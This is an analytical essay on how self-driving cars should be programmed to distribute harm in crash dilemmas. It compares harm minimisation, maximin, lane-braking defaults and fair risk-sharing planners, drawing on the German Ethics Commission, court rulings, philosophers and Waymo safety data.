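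The worked example can show how few people a mandate would need to deter from autonomous cars to do more harm than good. Suppose that full adoption would prevent 20,000 other road deaths a year, and that everyone would adopt if passengers could choose their settings. If all the settings are selfish, the dilemmas kill 3,000 people and the net saving is 17,000 lives. With a mandate the net saving is 19,000, but only if everyone still adopts. If the mandate keeps more than about a tenth of people in ordinary cars, it causes more deaths than it prevents. With 100 dilemmas a year instead of 1,000, that limit drops to about 1 per cent.

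This is the most serious objection to imposing a rule early, and it uses Gogoll and Müller's own method to argue against them. Takaguchi and colleagues point out that people who didn't know their future role would want the policy that saves the most lives overall. If mandates deter buyers, that policy is to let them choose their own setting, at least at first.

Takaguchi and colleagues suggest that governments could meet the objection by allowing personal settings at first and mandating harm minimisation once autonomous cars have largely replaced ordinary ones. By then few people would have an ordinary car to go back to. The change would be politically difficult, because the state would be removing protection that owners had paid for. The researchers also mention subsidies as a way to increase uptake.

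The deterrent effect might be small anyway. If dilemmas are very rare, a buyer who keeps an ordinary car to avoid them accepts a higher risk in every other kind of crash, and some buyers will understand this. Robotaxi passengers never buy the car, so their decision may depend more on the fare and the wait. People outside the car matter too, and *Goodness behind a wheel*, a study of moral judgment in traffic, suggests that ethics settings may increase public trust if they ensure that vehicles minimise harm and treat road users with due care. A government still can't work out from these points, or from surveys about hypothetical cars, how many buyers it would lose through the rule.

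### Minimising harm or protecting the worst-off

The prisoner's dilemma gives people a reason to want a common rule, but more than one rule would be better than everyone acting selfishly. Derek Leben, most fully in his book *Ethics for Robots*, also starts from the problem of cooperation among self-interested individuals but arrives at a different rule.

In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, Leben (2017) has the car estimate each person's chance of survival under each possible action, then take the action a self-interested person would agree to from a fair starting position. He adapts the theory of John Rawls, who imagined people choosing their society's rules behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides who they will be. Rawls thought they would follow maximin, which means making the worst position as good as possible. Gogoll and Müller use a very similar thought experiment, but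 the people in theirs minimise total harm.

Philosophical Disquisitions works through a case in which the rules conflict. Four pedestrians stumble into the road, and the car can either brake and hit them or swerve into a wall. Anyone the car doesn't sacrifice has a 99 per cent chance of survival.

| Action | Each pedestrian's chance of survival | Passenger's chance of survival | Expected deaths |
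|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 5% | 99% | 3.81 |
| Swerve into wall | 99% | 1% | 1.03 |

A car programmed to minimise harm compares the figures in the last column and swerves. A car programmed with Leben's rule compares the lowest chance of survival in each row, which is 5 per cent for braking and 1 per cent for swerving, and brakes. Braking results in almost three more expected deaths but keeps everyone's chance of survival at 5 per cent or higher.

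If the pedestrians had the 1 per cent chance of survival and the passenger the 5 per cent, Leben's rule would make the car swerve, as harm minimisation would in both cases. Under Leben's rule, a difference of four percentage points therefore determines whether the car hits one person or four. It is hard to believe that a car could estimate survival that precisely in the second before a crash.

Ties are more troubling still. When two actions have equally bad worst outcomes, Leben's procedure sets those outcomes aside and compares the next worst. If nothing separates the actions, it chooses at random. Suppose that everyone the car might hit would have a 5 per cent chance of surviving. Setting aside the 5s leaves only 99s on both sides, so the procedure, taken literally, would toss a coin between hitting four people and hitting one. In the earlier example of 1,000 dilemmas with certain deaths,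 coin tosses would kill about 2,000 people a year, compared with 3,000 under selfish settings and about 1,000 under harm minimisation.

Leben replies that every moral rule gives counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently, and that maximin looks more attractive to people who really don't know who they will be. The reply is not convincing in this case, because a person with an equal chance of being any of the five would have about a 76 per cent risk of death if the car braked and 21 per cent if it swerved. To prefer braking, that person would have to care only about the worst position and ignore how likely they were to be in it.

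Both rules also create odd incentives. Leben's rule favours whoever is most fragile, so in principle people could gain protection by taking fewer precautions. He thinks crash dilemmas are too rare for anyone to act on this, since precautions help in every other crash. Under harm minimisation, a full car is less likely to give way, and Gogoll and Müller consider whether people would share rides, or even pay others to accompany them, for protection. They would welcome more ride sharing and think it very unlikely that people would pay for companions.

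A third candidate rule comes from Lawlor (2021), who argues in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles* that a car should brake without leaving its lane, however many people are in it, unless it can swerve without putting anyone else at risk. In one of his cases, seven people are waiting to cross a road. One runs, having judged correctly that she can get clear of the approaching car's lane. Five follow too late, and one stays on the pavement. The car can brake and hit the five, or swerve into either the first runner or the person on the pavement. Under harm minimisation, either swerve is better than braking, and the two swerves are equally good. Most people would see a large difference between the two, because a pavement is supposed to be safe. Lawlor adds that a car which swerved into the first runner would let the five endanger her through their own bad judgment.

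Lawlor does not want the car to assign blame, since it cannot tell whether someone ran into the road or was blown there by a gust of wind. It only has to know where people are entitled to be. Gogoll and Müller liken simplified crash cases to social scientists' models. Lawlor thinks they are more like laboratory experiments, which change one feature at a time to see whether it matters, and his case gives good reason to think that location does. But a state that adopted his rule would give up some of the saved lives that made a mandate attractive. If the rule also forbade swerving at the passenger's expense, and the three pedestrians in the worked example were in the car's lane, 3,000 people a year would die, as many as if every car put its passenger first.

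### Mercedes-Benz and its occupants

Without a common rule, carmakers make these decisions, and the public may learn of them by accident. In October 2016 *Car and Driver* published an interview with Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver assistance and active safety at Mercedes-Benz, from the Paris motor show. The magazine reported that all the company's future level 4 and 5 cars would give priority to the people inside, and quoted him as saying, "Save the one in the car." Taylor (2016), in *Save the driver, says Benz*, wrote that the company had "unequivocally answered" the question of whom to save, even for a case that set the car's occupants against ten pedestrians.

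*Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders* (Morris, 2016) reports that von Hugo defended protecting a car's occupants on the grounds of uncertainty. Crashes are chaotic, and if a car sacrifices its occupants, no one can know in advance what will happen to the people it was meant to save. Harm minimisation already allows for this. Suppose that staying on course would certainly kill three pedestrians, and that hitting a wall would certainly kill the passenger but give each pedestrian only a 30 per cent chance of survival. Hitting the wall would save 0.9 pedestrians on average and kill one passenger, so an impartial car would also stay on course. If each pedestrian's chance were 40 per cent, hitting the wall would save 1.2 on average, and an impartial car would hit it. Programming a car to protect its passenger even then would be partial, and uncertainty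 would not justify it.

Daimler, Mercedes's parent company, soon issued a correction, which Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* printed in full. Daimler said that the quotation was wrong and that neither programmers nor automated systems were "entitled to weigh the value of human lives". It also said that it had never decided in favour of occupants and was working to keep its cars out of dilemmas altogether. A Mercedes spokesman told Jalopnik that *Car and Driver* had left out some of von Hugo's words, but the magazine said nobody had notified it of a mistake.

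Mercedes has continued to work on avoidance. In *Riding Along with Mercedes and its in-city driver assistance system*, Baldwin (2026) describes von Hugo demonstrating a car in San Francisco that moved over slightly when a pedestrian seemed about to step into the street. The company calls this system a co-driver, not autonomous driving.

Whichever version of the interview is accurate, no one outside the company helped set or withdraw the policy. The correction also left open how a planner should score its options once avoidance has failed. Competition would probably push companies to favour their customers in that scoring. Bracanović quotes a hypothetical case by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan in which two companies' cars each eliminate 80 per cent of road deaths. The remaining deaths are split equally between passengers and pedestrians with the first company's cars,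 while nine pedestrians die for every passenger with the second's. The three researchers expect buyers to flock to the second company. An impartial manufacturer would then lose sales to one that favoured passengers, so companies would face the same problem as Johanna.

Daimler promised to implement the law and whatever society found acceptable, which fits the case for a common rule. But it also said that German law does not permit a decision in favour of one person and against another. If that is correct, the law rules out a car that always saves its occupants, but it also prevents a state from ordering cars to kill one passenger to save three pedestrians.

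## The case against programming any choice between lives

Eight months after Daimler's correction, a German expert commission also rejected weighing one life against another. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), sets out 20 rules for self-driving technology. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the commission. Its 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop and senior managers from Daimler and Volkswagen.

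### Rules 7 to 9

Rule 7 puts people before property and animals. If a car can avoid injuring a person by hitting a parked van or a dog, its software must accept that damage, as far as the technology allows. The commission knew of exceptions, such as damage that could make a road tanker spill oil or cut off a large city's electricity. It adopted the rule anyway, because engineers can implement it and it should reduce harm in most cases.

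In Rule 8, the commission argues that a choice between one human life and another depends on the particular situation, including people's unpredictable behaviour, so nobody can standardise or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. It adds that under German criminal law, a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily to blame. A court decides whether to blame the driver afterwards, from the circumstances of that case, whereas a programmer would have to decide beforehand for every crash of that type. It is therefore hard to derive a general permission from the excuse given to one frightened driver.

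Complexity alone doesn't justify treating lives differently from property, though the point about criminal law is a good one. The exceptions to rule 7 are complex too, and the commission accepted an imperfect rule there. The main reason for not programming choices between lives has to be the moral one given in rule 9.

Under rule 9, software must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition, or offset one life against another. Under the same rule, programming cars in a general way so that fewer people are hurt "may be justifiable". People who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't, so a car may not mount the pavement and kill a bystander to save its passenger.

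The ban on personal features has little effect at present because current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, as Hölzer (2025) points out in *Enter Technico*, a review of a book on self-driving dilemmas. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, adds that sensors have more trouble detecting small people, such as children. Developers who want to correct this need training data that labels children as a separate group. So a car may have to recognise children to avoid hitting them, but the ban would require it to ignore their age if it cannot avoid everyone.

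The last part of rule 9 is harder to apply. In the commission's example, a car on a hillside road detects several children playing ahead and must either continue towards them or drive over the cliff with its occupant. The commission holds that nobody may oblige the occupant to die for others, which seems to rule out driving over the cliff. But if the children count as uninvolved, the car must not sacrifice them either. The two principles are compatible only if staying on course does not count as sacrificing the children.

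### Human dignity and the hijacked aircraft

The ban on offsetting rests on human dignity, which the first article of Germany's constitution protects. The commission relies on the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, which concerned hijacked aircraft.

In January 2003 an armed man seized a small plane, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. After about half an hour it became clear that he was confused and acting alone, and he landed once his demands had been met. Two years later, with this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 in mind, Germany's parliament passed the Aviation Security Act. It allowed the armed forces, as a last resort, to shoot down an aircraft that someone meant to use to kill people. Six people who often flew challenged this provision because they might one day be aboard such a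 plane, and the court declared it void.

The court reasoned that the state must not turn a person into a "mere object". The passengers of a hijacked plane are already helpless against the hijackers. If the state shoots the plane down, it also treats them as objects, because it kills them "as a means to save others" and decides alone whether they live.

The court rejected the argument that the passengers are doomed anyway. It said that a life has the same protection however little of it remains, and that nobody on the ground could usually be sure the passengers were doomed. A pilots' association had told the judges that fighter crews can see little of what happens aboard and that the hijackers' aims can often only be guessed until the end. The court also rejected the argument that people who board a plane consent to the risk of being shot down, calling it "an entirely preposterous fiction".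 It agreed that the state must protect the people on the ground, but only by means that the constitution allows. It found that shooting down a plane with only the attackers aboard would not violate human dignity, since they are responsible for the danger and could end it at any time.

Suppose a law ordered cars to swerve into one bystander whenever this would spare three pedestrians. Like the aviation law, it would authorise killing an innocent person to benefit others, based on a hurried and uncertain forecast. The bystander's complaint is in one respect stronger than the airline passengers', because the passengers would probably have died within minutes anyway, whereas the bystander would have survived.

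The judgment applies less directly to a rule that a manufacturer chooses, because the court was deciding what the state may authorise. The court also did not decide how criminal law should treat someone who gave the order to shoot. The Ethics Commission acknowledges that constitutional lawyers and ethicists disagree about whether the court was right.

### Equal risk and the comparison with vaccination

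The commission endorses the judgment but says that crash software is a different case, because engineers writing the program don't yet know who will be hurt. It therefore thinks that programming for the "lowest possible number of persons injured or killed" could be compatible with human dignity if it lowered every road user's risk equally. Such a program would have been in the interest of even the people it later killed, until they could be identified. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand but lowers everyone's risk of infection.

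Hardly any crash rule would meet this condition if taken literally. In the earlier example of a country with 1,000 dilemmas a year, harm minimisation makes the average person much safer than selfish settings do, and people who never ride in an autonomous car gain the most. But it raises the risk for commuters who ride a lot and walk little. The condition would have to be loosened, for example to require that nearly everyone becomes safer.

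A more serious difficulty is that the same argument would have justified the aviation law. When parliament passed it, nobody knew who would be aboard the next hijacked plane. Anyone equally likely to be on the plane or in the building below had good reason to want the law, because it would have made them safer overall. The court still struck it down, even though it was a general law and not an order to shoot at particular passengers.

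The commission could reply that a minister who orders an aircraft shot down knows that particular people are aboard, while a programmer never has to make a decision with such knowledge. But parliament could have spared the minister that decision by having a missile battery fire automatically under fixed conditions. The court seems unlikely to have found this more respectful of the passengers.

The commission doesn't apply its argument consistently. It refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and it classes every killing or serious injury by an autonomous vehicle as a wrong. It compares such a death to one caused by a faulty airbag, which is also a wrong, although the manufacturer isn't liable if it took all reasonable steps to reduce the risk. One way to reconcile these statements is to let software reduce injuries by driving more slowly, braking earlier or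 softening an impact, but never by picking a victim. That rule would be sensible, but the commission's wording also covers programming for the lowest possible number of deaths, which does pick victims in a crash dilemma.

The commission's members also failed to agree about situations in which several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many can be saved. Suppose a car cannot stop and six people are in the road ahead, five on one side and one on the other. The commission wrote that it would "appear reasonable" to demand the course that kills the fewest people, but it recommended further study. This gap matters because a ban on offsetting does the most harm when everyone involved is already at risk.

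### Bracanović's trilemma

Bracanović agrees with the commission about offsetting but doesn't rely only on dignity. He describes the choice between personal settings, mandatory settings and no settings as a trilemma, and argues that the first two options are unacceptable under two rival moral theories, Immanuel Kant's deontology and utilitarianism. Kant's deontology holds that some ways of treating people are wrong whatever good they achieve, while utilitarianism judges acts or rules by their effects on everyone's welfare.

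Kant held that nobody may use another person merely as a means. Bracanović takes this to rule out using people in ways they have not agreed to and presumably would not. A customer who orders a pizza uses the delivery driver to get dinner, and the driver uses the customer to earn a wage, which is fine because both agree. The customer cannot assume that the driver would also agree to be run over so that the customer's car does not crash into a truck. A selfish personal setting uses other road users without such agreement. Utilitarians would also object to it, because it counts the passenger's life for more than other people's and leads to more deaths.

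Bracanović thinks the Kantian objection applies equally to a state that imposes harm minimisation. He imagines a committee that can freeze time just before a crash and discuss at leisure whom the car should hit. No matter how wise its members are, they use the victims merely as means if they decide without asking them. A referendum would not help, because a majority can be wrong about what is morally permissible. He also repeats the commission's charge that a mandatory setting is paternalistic.

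His utilitarian objection is more surprising, since harm minimisation sounds like a utilitarian policy. He borrows a case from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, in which five hospital patients each need a different organ and a healthy man who has come in for tests is a match for all of them. Killing him would save all five. Most utilitarians still reject this, because people would be afraid to go near hospitals if they knew such things happened there. Bracanović expects a mandatory crash rule to spread the same kind of fear, and to more people, since almost everyone uses the roads. The fear would be worse if cars took account of people's health, age, jobs or criminal records, or if nobody could explain how a learning system had made its choice.

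The prediction that such a rule would make people live in fear is doubtful. Ordinary traffic already kills people at random, and most of us cross the street without terror. Bracanović accepts that a rule that made everyone safer might reduce anxiety, and says his point is conceptual, not psychological. But a utilitarian objection based on fear depends on how much fear the rule would cause. Without evidence about that, the objection gives a utilitarian little reason to reject a rule that would save lives.

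Bracanović admits that a mandatory setting would prevent the most deaths of the three options and that having no setting would come second. He still prefers no setting because he thinks it offers the best ratio of lives saved to moral damage done. He points out that societies also refuse to torture kidnappers or pay ransoms, even when either might save someone.

He may overstate how many deaths his position would allow. For the sake of argument, he supposes that cars without settings would eliminate 80 per cent of road deaths and that settings would eliminate the remaining 20. No setting could do that, because in many dilemmas somebody dies whatever the car does. The real difference is probably far smaller, which makes it easier to accept a few more deaths for a principle but does not show that the principle is correct.

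### Is the survival lottery a fair comparison?

Bracanović also compares mandatory settings to a scheme the philosopher John Harris invented in *The Survival Lottery* (1975). Two dying patients, one who needs a heart and one who needs lungs, propose giving everyone a number. Whenever no organs are available from natural deaths, a computer would draw the number of a healthy person, and doctors would kill that person to save two or more others. If transplants always worked, everyone's chance of reaching old age might go up.

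Bracanović expects his readers to find Harris's lottery monstrous. Harris wanted to show how hard it is to say why. He answered the objection that people would live in terror by saying that the chance of being drawn might be smaller than the risk of dying on the roads, which few people fear. Another objection is that the patients would die naturally, whereas the donor would be killed. Harris replied that people who could change what happens and decide not to are also determining the result. He conceded that the right of self-defence and a persistent moral intuition both count against the lottery.

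Singer (1977), in *Utility and the Survival Lottery*, agreed with Harris about killing and letting die but raised a practical objection. If anyone with a failing heart could get a new one from a healthier person, people would have less reason to look after their own, and more hearts would fail. That problem is much milder on the road, because a pedestrian who relied on cars to swerve would still be the likely victim whenever a car could not. Singer also suggested making the lottery voluntary, so that only members could benefit from it or die for it. Passengers could join such a scheme when they get into a car, but pedestrians have no practical way to stay out.

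The comparison also fails because the car doesn't use the bystander in the way that the surgeon uses the donor. In a passage that Harris (1978) quotes, Hanink, a critic of the lottery, argues that the patients cannot have the donor killed without intentionally seeking his death, while a doctor can fail to save them without seeking theirs. If the donor had never existed, both patients would have died for lack of his organs. But if a car swerves away from three pedestrians and kills a bystander, the bystander's presence does nothing to save them, since they would also have survived if the pavement had been empty.

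Someone who opposes all offsetting can answer with the aviation case. The passengers' presence did nothing to protect the people on the ground, because an empty aircraft could have been shot down just as effectively, yet the Federal Constitutional Court said that the state would be using the passengers as a means. The court must have had a broader wrong in mind, perhaps deciding that some innocent people will die so that others can live. A ban on offsetting needs this broader idea, which is more open to dispute than a ban on harvesting organs.

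The source of the danger also differs. Harris's patients face diseases that their doctors did not cause, whereas in a crash dilemma the car is the threat. As Hölzer recounts, Philippa Foot thought that the driver of her runaway tram has a duty not to kill on either track, and so may turn towards the one person as the lesser harm. A carmaker seems to be in a similar position, since it can hardly say that it merely failed to rescue five people if its car runs into them.

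The fairness of the lottery comparison therefore depends on where people are. A bystander on the pavement resembles the healthy donor, because she was safe until somebody decided to involve her. When six people are in the path of a car that cannot stop, none of them resembles the donor, because all six are already in danger. Steering towards one instead of five determines which of them are hit. The lottery partly supports rule 9's protection of uninvolved people, but gives almost no support to a ban on counting lives among people who are all in the car's way.

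### A car without a rule still hits someone

*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* describes a plausible dilemma in which a self-driving car is crossing a two-lane bridge when a bus in the other lane swerves in front of it. The car can brake and hit the bus, or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. A car with no rule for choosing between lives will still do one or the other, and its makers can find out which by running the scenario in a simulator a few thousand times.

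If a car has no rule for preferring five lives to one, what it does will depend on the rest of its software. Suppose its planner adds 1,000 penalty points to any path that hits people, however many there are. Braking would hit five pedestrians and add 20 points for harsh deceleration. Swerving would hit one and add 35 points for sideways force and leaving the lane. The car brakes because 1,020 points is less than 1,035, and five people die because the swerve would have been rougher. If the engineers remove the points for comfort and lane-keeping, the two paths tie, and the car may take whichever is listed first. The engineers have avoided ranking lives, but the software still determines who is hit, and for a worse reason than a ranking would give.

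The effect on the number of deaths also depends on this default. Suppose there are 1,000 dilemmas a year, each involving a car with one passenger, and all the deaths are certain. In half of them, three pedestrians are in the car's lane and the only escape is into a wall. In the other half, a fallen tree blocks the lane and the only escape is onto a pavement where three people are standing.

| Yearly deaths | Pedestrians in the lane (500 cases) | Tree in the lane (500 cases) | Total |
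|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish setting | 1,500 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| No ranking of lives, car brakes in its lane | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Harm minimisation | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

These figures fit Bracanović's ranking, which puts cars without a setting second. But if every dilemma were of the first kind, cars that braked in their lane would kill 3,000 people, as many as selfish cars would. His claim that cars without a setting save more lives than selfish ones therefore depends on how they behave in a dilemma, which he doesn't specify.

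Leaving out a rule may not be morally different from choosing one. Hölzer reports that Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, whose book he reviews, describe not swerving as a conscious decision to let "fate" take its course. Singer held that people are responsible for what they deliberately allow as well as for what they directly bring about. A carmaker that has seen the simulations and could change the result makes a decision when it releases the software anyway.

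A car that always brakes in its lane still differs from one programmed to weigh lives, though the difference is smaller than opponents of ethics settings need for their argument. The braking car responds only to where people are, not to who they are or how many there are. Nobody dies because a program judged their death acceptable for the sake of saving others. People can also learn what such a car will do and keep out of its way. These advantages help explain why Hölzer wants braking to be the default, a proposal that is partly a question for lawmakers.

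But the advantages of braking in the lane are reasons for a particular default, which the company has to defend like any other policy. "Brake in the lane" is an ethics setting in the sense used so far, because it determines who bears the risk, even though it contains no rule for ranking lives. Its advantages may well justify a somewhat higher number of deaths, especially if the alternative is to hit people who were safe. They are much less convincing when six people are already in the car's path and it could steer towards one of them instead of the other five.

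### Leaving it to chance

Lin finds even a random choice troubling, though it seems to avoid ranking anyone. He imagines a car that will kill both an eight-year-old girl and an 80-year-old woman if it goes straight, but only one of them if it swerves. He thinks going straight is much worse than swerving either way, since two people die instead of one. He also thinks it would be wrong to choose by age. That leaves something like a coin toss, but the car would then be choosing between lives without any deliberation, when he thinks there may be reasons, however distasteful, to prefer one person.

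His objection is not very strong in this case. If the designers have thought about age and concluded that it must not count, the coin toss is the result of deliberation. It saves one life, gives both people an equal chance and complies with the ban on personal features. Nobody dies so that somebody else can live, because without the swerve both would die. An absolute ban on choosing between lives would give the worst result here, which is a serious argument against it.

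Lin's objection is much stronger when the numbers differ. Suppose a car must hit either five people or one. A coin toss kills three people on average. A weighted draw, which picks one of the six at random and spares that person's side, would save the five in five cases out of six and kill about 1.7 people on average. A fixed rule of always steering towards the one person kills one. The weighted draw gives that person some chance of surviving, but on average it kills two more people in every three crashes than the fixed rule does. Someone who did not know which of the six they would be should prefer the fixed rule.

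Choosing at random also doesn't justify involving a person who was safe. A coin toss between three pedestrians in the road and a bystander on the pavement gives the bystander an even chance of death when she had faced almost none. Harris's lottery also picks its organ donors at random, but that doesn't make it easier to accept. Bracanović likewise thinks it would be no fairer to pick organ donors at random from the general public than from a particular group. A coin toss is best suited to cases like Lin's, in which everyone is already in danger, the numbers are equal and the only remaining reasons for a preference are ones the car must ignore.

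## The case for sharing out risk fairly

The proposals so far all concern what a car should do when it is about to hit someone. Supporters of a fourth position think this moment gets too much attention. Even in ordinary driving, a car often makes one person slightly safer and another slightly less safe, and these supporters want designers to divide that risk fairly.

In one patented design, a self-driving car is in the middle lane of a motorway, with a large lorry on its left and a small car on its right. The self-driving car moves slightly away from the lorry and towards the small car, presumably because hitting the small car would do less harm overall. Nobody is in immediate danger and the manoeuvre is probably legal. But over millions of miles, lorry drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, and neither group has agreed to this. If poorer people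 mostly drive the small, cheap cars, a rule that looks purely technical could leave them with a larger share of the risk.

### Two equally safe fleets

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan make the same point about whole fleets, using the example of two companies whose cars are equally safe overall. The remaining deaths are split evenly in one fleet and nine to one against pedestrians in the other. This difference could come entirely from how fast the cars approach crossings and how much room they leave for pedestrians, without any car facing a crash dilemma.

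The case is more troubling when it includes a baseline. Suppose, with invented figures, that crashes kill 800 people in cars and 200 pedestrians each year in a city where humans do all the driving.

| Yearly deaths | In cars | On foot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| First company | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Second company | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Same reduction for both groups | 160 | 40 | 200 |

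The second company cuts deaths in cars by 97.5 per cent and pedestrian deaths by only 10 per cent. Even the first company, with its equal split, cuts deaths in cars by 87.5 per cent and pedestrian deaths by 50 per cent. A fair division could therefore mean equal numbers of deaths, equal percentage reductions, or a larger share of the risk for people in cars than either of these implies, since pedestrians endanger hardly anyone else.

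In the Brookings essay, Heather Roff reaches a similar view through the mathematics of planning. She expects autonomous vehicles to rely on a model called a partially observed Markov decision process. The car cannot determine the exact state of the road, so it assigns probabilities to the possible states and updates them with each observation. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward over time, giving less weight to later rewards. To teach such a system how to act in a trolley case, engineers would have to stage the case hundreds or thousands of times and specify the right outcome each time. Because training cannot supply that judgment, she locates the ethical question in the objectives engineers choose.

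This argument applies just as well to ordinary driving, so it doesn't show that crash dilemmas are a different kind of problem. Engineers can't train a car to leave a cyclist the right amount of room until they have decided how much a small risk to the cyclist counts against a few seconds of the passenger's time. Roff makes a better practical point, which she takes from the philosopher Allen Wood. Hardly anyone would face a trolley case if trolleys were safer, bystanders could not reach the switches and signs kept people off the tracks. The equivalent for a car is to slow down near parked vans.

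### How often a car faces a dilemma

Engineers sometimes go further and say that these choices never arise, because a well-designed car sees danger early and brakes. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas, enough to test part of this claim. The company compares them with human drivers in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It reports that its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (about 3, where human drivers would have had about 58) and 82 per cent fewer with any injury, regardless of who was at fault.

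| Crashes with an injury over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The human figures include an upward correction for injury crashes not reported to the police. Without it, the overall reduction would still be about three-quarters. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

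In these figures, Waymo's cars had 24 injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, or about one in every 11 million miles. A Waymo post from September 2026 equates the company's total distance with more than 300 human lifetimes of driving, so there was about one such crash in every twelve lifetimes. Even if all these crashes had been crash dilemmas, dilemmas that end with an injury to someone on foot or on two wheels would be very rare.

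But crash data cannot show that dilemmas never happen. The records list injuries, airbags and types of crash, not the other paths a car could have taken, and dilemmas in which nobody is hurt don't appear in injury statistics. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, a news report, describes a Waymo car that hit a child outside a school in Santa Monica. A preliminary investigation found that the car braked from about 17 mph. Waymo said it had slowed to about 6 mph by the time it hit the child, who reported only minor injuries. These facts don't show whether the car could have swerved, or who would have been in the way if it had. They do suggest that speed mattered a great deal, because a car at 6 mph has only about an eighth of the energy it has at 17 mph.

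Even if Waymo had reviewed all 271.3 million miles and found no dilemmas, there could still be many once autonomous vehicles were widespread. If dilemmas happened once every 90 million miles on average, there would be a 5 per cent chance of finding none in that distance. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, so that rate would mean about 35,000 dilemmas a year if autonomous vehicles did all the driving. Relative to population, this is close to the 1,000 a year in the earlier example of a country of 10 million people. The true number may be far lower, but the evidence falls far short of showing that dilemmas never happen.

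The same data partly show how the benefits are divided. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo car fell by 95 per cent, and injury crashes with pedestrians fell by 93 per cent. On these measures, Waymo differs from the second company, whose cars made pedestrians hardly any safer. The comparison is rough, though, because the federal crash reports behind it give only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people hurt. When a Waymo car and another vehicle collide, the published figures don't show which vehicle's occupants were more badly hurt.

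### A planner that divides risk

In 2020 an expert group of the European Commission published 20 recommendations on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles. Geisslinger and colleagues report that the group treats dilemmas as a limiting case of risk management, meaning that a choice between victims is an ordinary decision about risk in which the probabilities are very high. The group calls for "shared ethical principles" to guide risk management, and it wants cyclists and pedestrians to have similar protection to other road users.

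Geisslinger's team turned this approach into a working trajectory planner. For every candidate path, it estimates the risk to each person nearby, including the passenger. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, so a 2 per cent chance of a collision with a harm of 0.5 gives a risk of 0.01. The planner calculates this for each moment along the path and keeps the highest value.

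Harm is scored from 0 to 1 according to the probability that a crash of that kind causes at least a serious injury. The team fitted the relationship to US crash records, with separate curves for people inside vehicles and for people without that protection. Harm depends on where the impact lands and on how much the collision changes a person's speed, which depends on the masses of the two parties. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist at a closing speed of 10 metres a second, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 100 kg, the cyclist's speed changes by about 9.4 metres a second and the car's by only 0.6. The planner ignores damage to property.

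The planner then applies a maximum acceptable risk. It can choose a path above this limit only when no path below it is available. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that society already sets such limits indirectly, since a speed limit trades some safety for quicker journeys. The risk part of a path's score has four terms.

| Principle | What the term measures |
|---|---|
| Lowest overall risk ("Bayes") | The average risk of everyone involved |
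| Equality | The average difference in risk between each pair of people |
| Priority for the worst-off ("maximin") | The greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1 |
| Responsibility | A discount on the risk of people who helped to create the danger |

The risk cost is w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R, where each J is a term in the table and each w is a weight. The discount for responsibility (J_R) has the same weight as the average risk (J_B).

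The planner discounts the safety of road users according to their responsibility, which can come from three sources. The first is breaking traffic rules, which the planner detects by working out everywhere a person could legally reach and checking whether the collision would happen outside that area. The second is driving a motor vehicle, which always brings a small discount because the vehicle's mass endangers others. The third is having had more room to avoid the crash, as when a driver runs into the car in front. The discount must stay below 100 per cent so that everyone's safety still counts.

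The team says the planner never tries to increase a responsible person's risk for no benefit. But the printed formula doesn't guarantee this, because it divides the total risk by the number of people but not the discount. With four people involved, the formula would add a quarter of the risk to someone with a 50 per cent discount and then subtract half of it, so endangering that person would lower the score the planner tries to minimise. The team presumably meant to divide both, and the example below does so.

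### Two paths past a cyclist

Suppose a car with one passenger comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road, with a concrete pillar on the far side. The car can pass close to the cyclist or swing wide towards the pillar. Comfort and journey time are the same either way. Risks are given in thousandths. The probabilities are invented and far too high for normal overtaking, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow.

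| | Close pass | Wide pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 2% × 0.5 = 10 | 0.4% × 0.5 = 2 |
| Passenger's risk | 0 | 1.5% × 0.6 = 9 |
| Average risk | 5 | 5.5 |
| Difference in risk | 10 | 7 |
| Greatest possible harm | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A selfish planner chooses the close pass, which carries no risk for the passenger. A planner that minimises average risk also chooses it, because its average risk is 5, compared with 5.5 for the wide pass. If equality counts as much as the average, the planner chooses the wide pass, which has the lower score (5.5 + 7 = 12.5, compared with 5 + 10 = 15). If the average gets more than six times the weight of equality, the planner chooses the close pass again.

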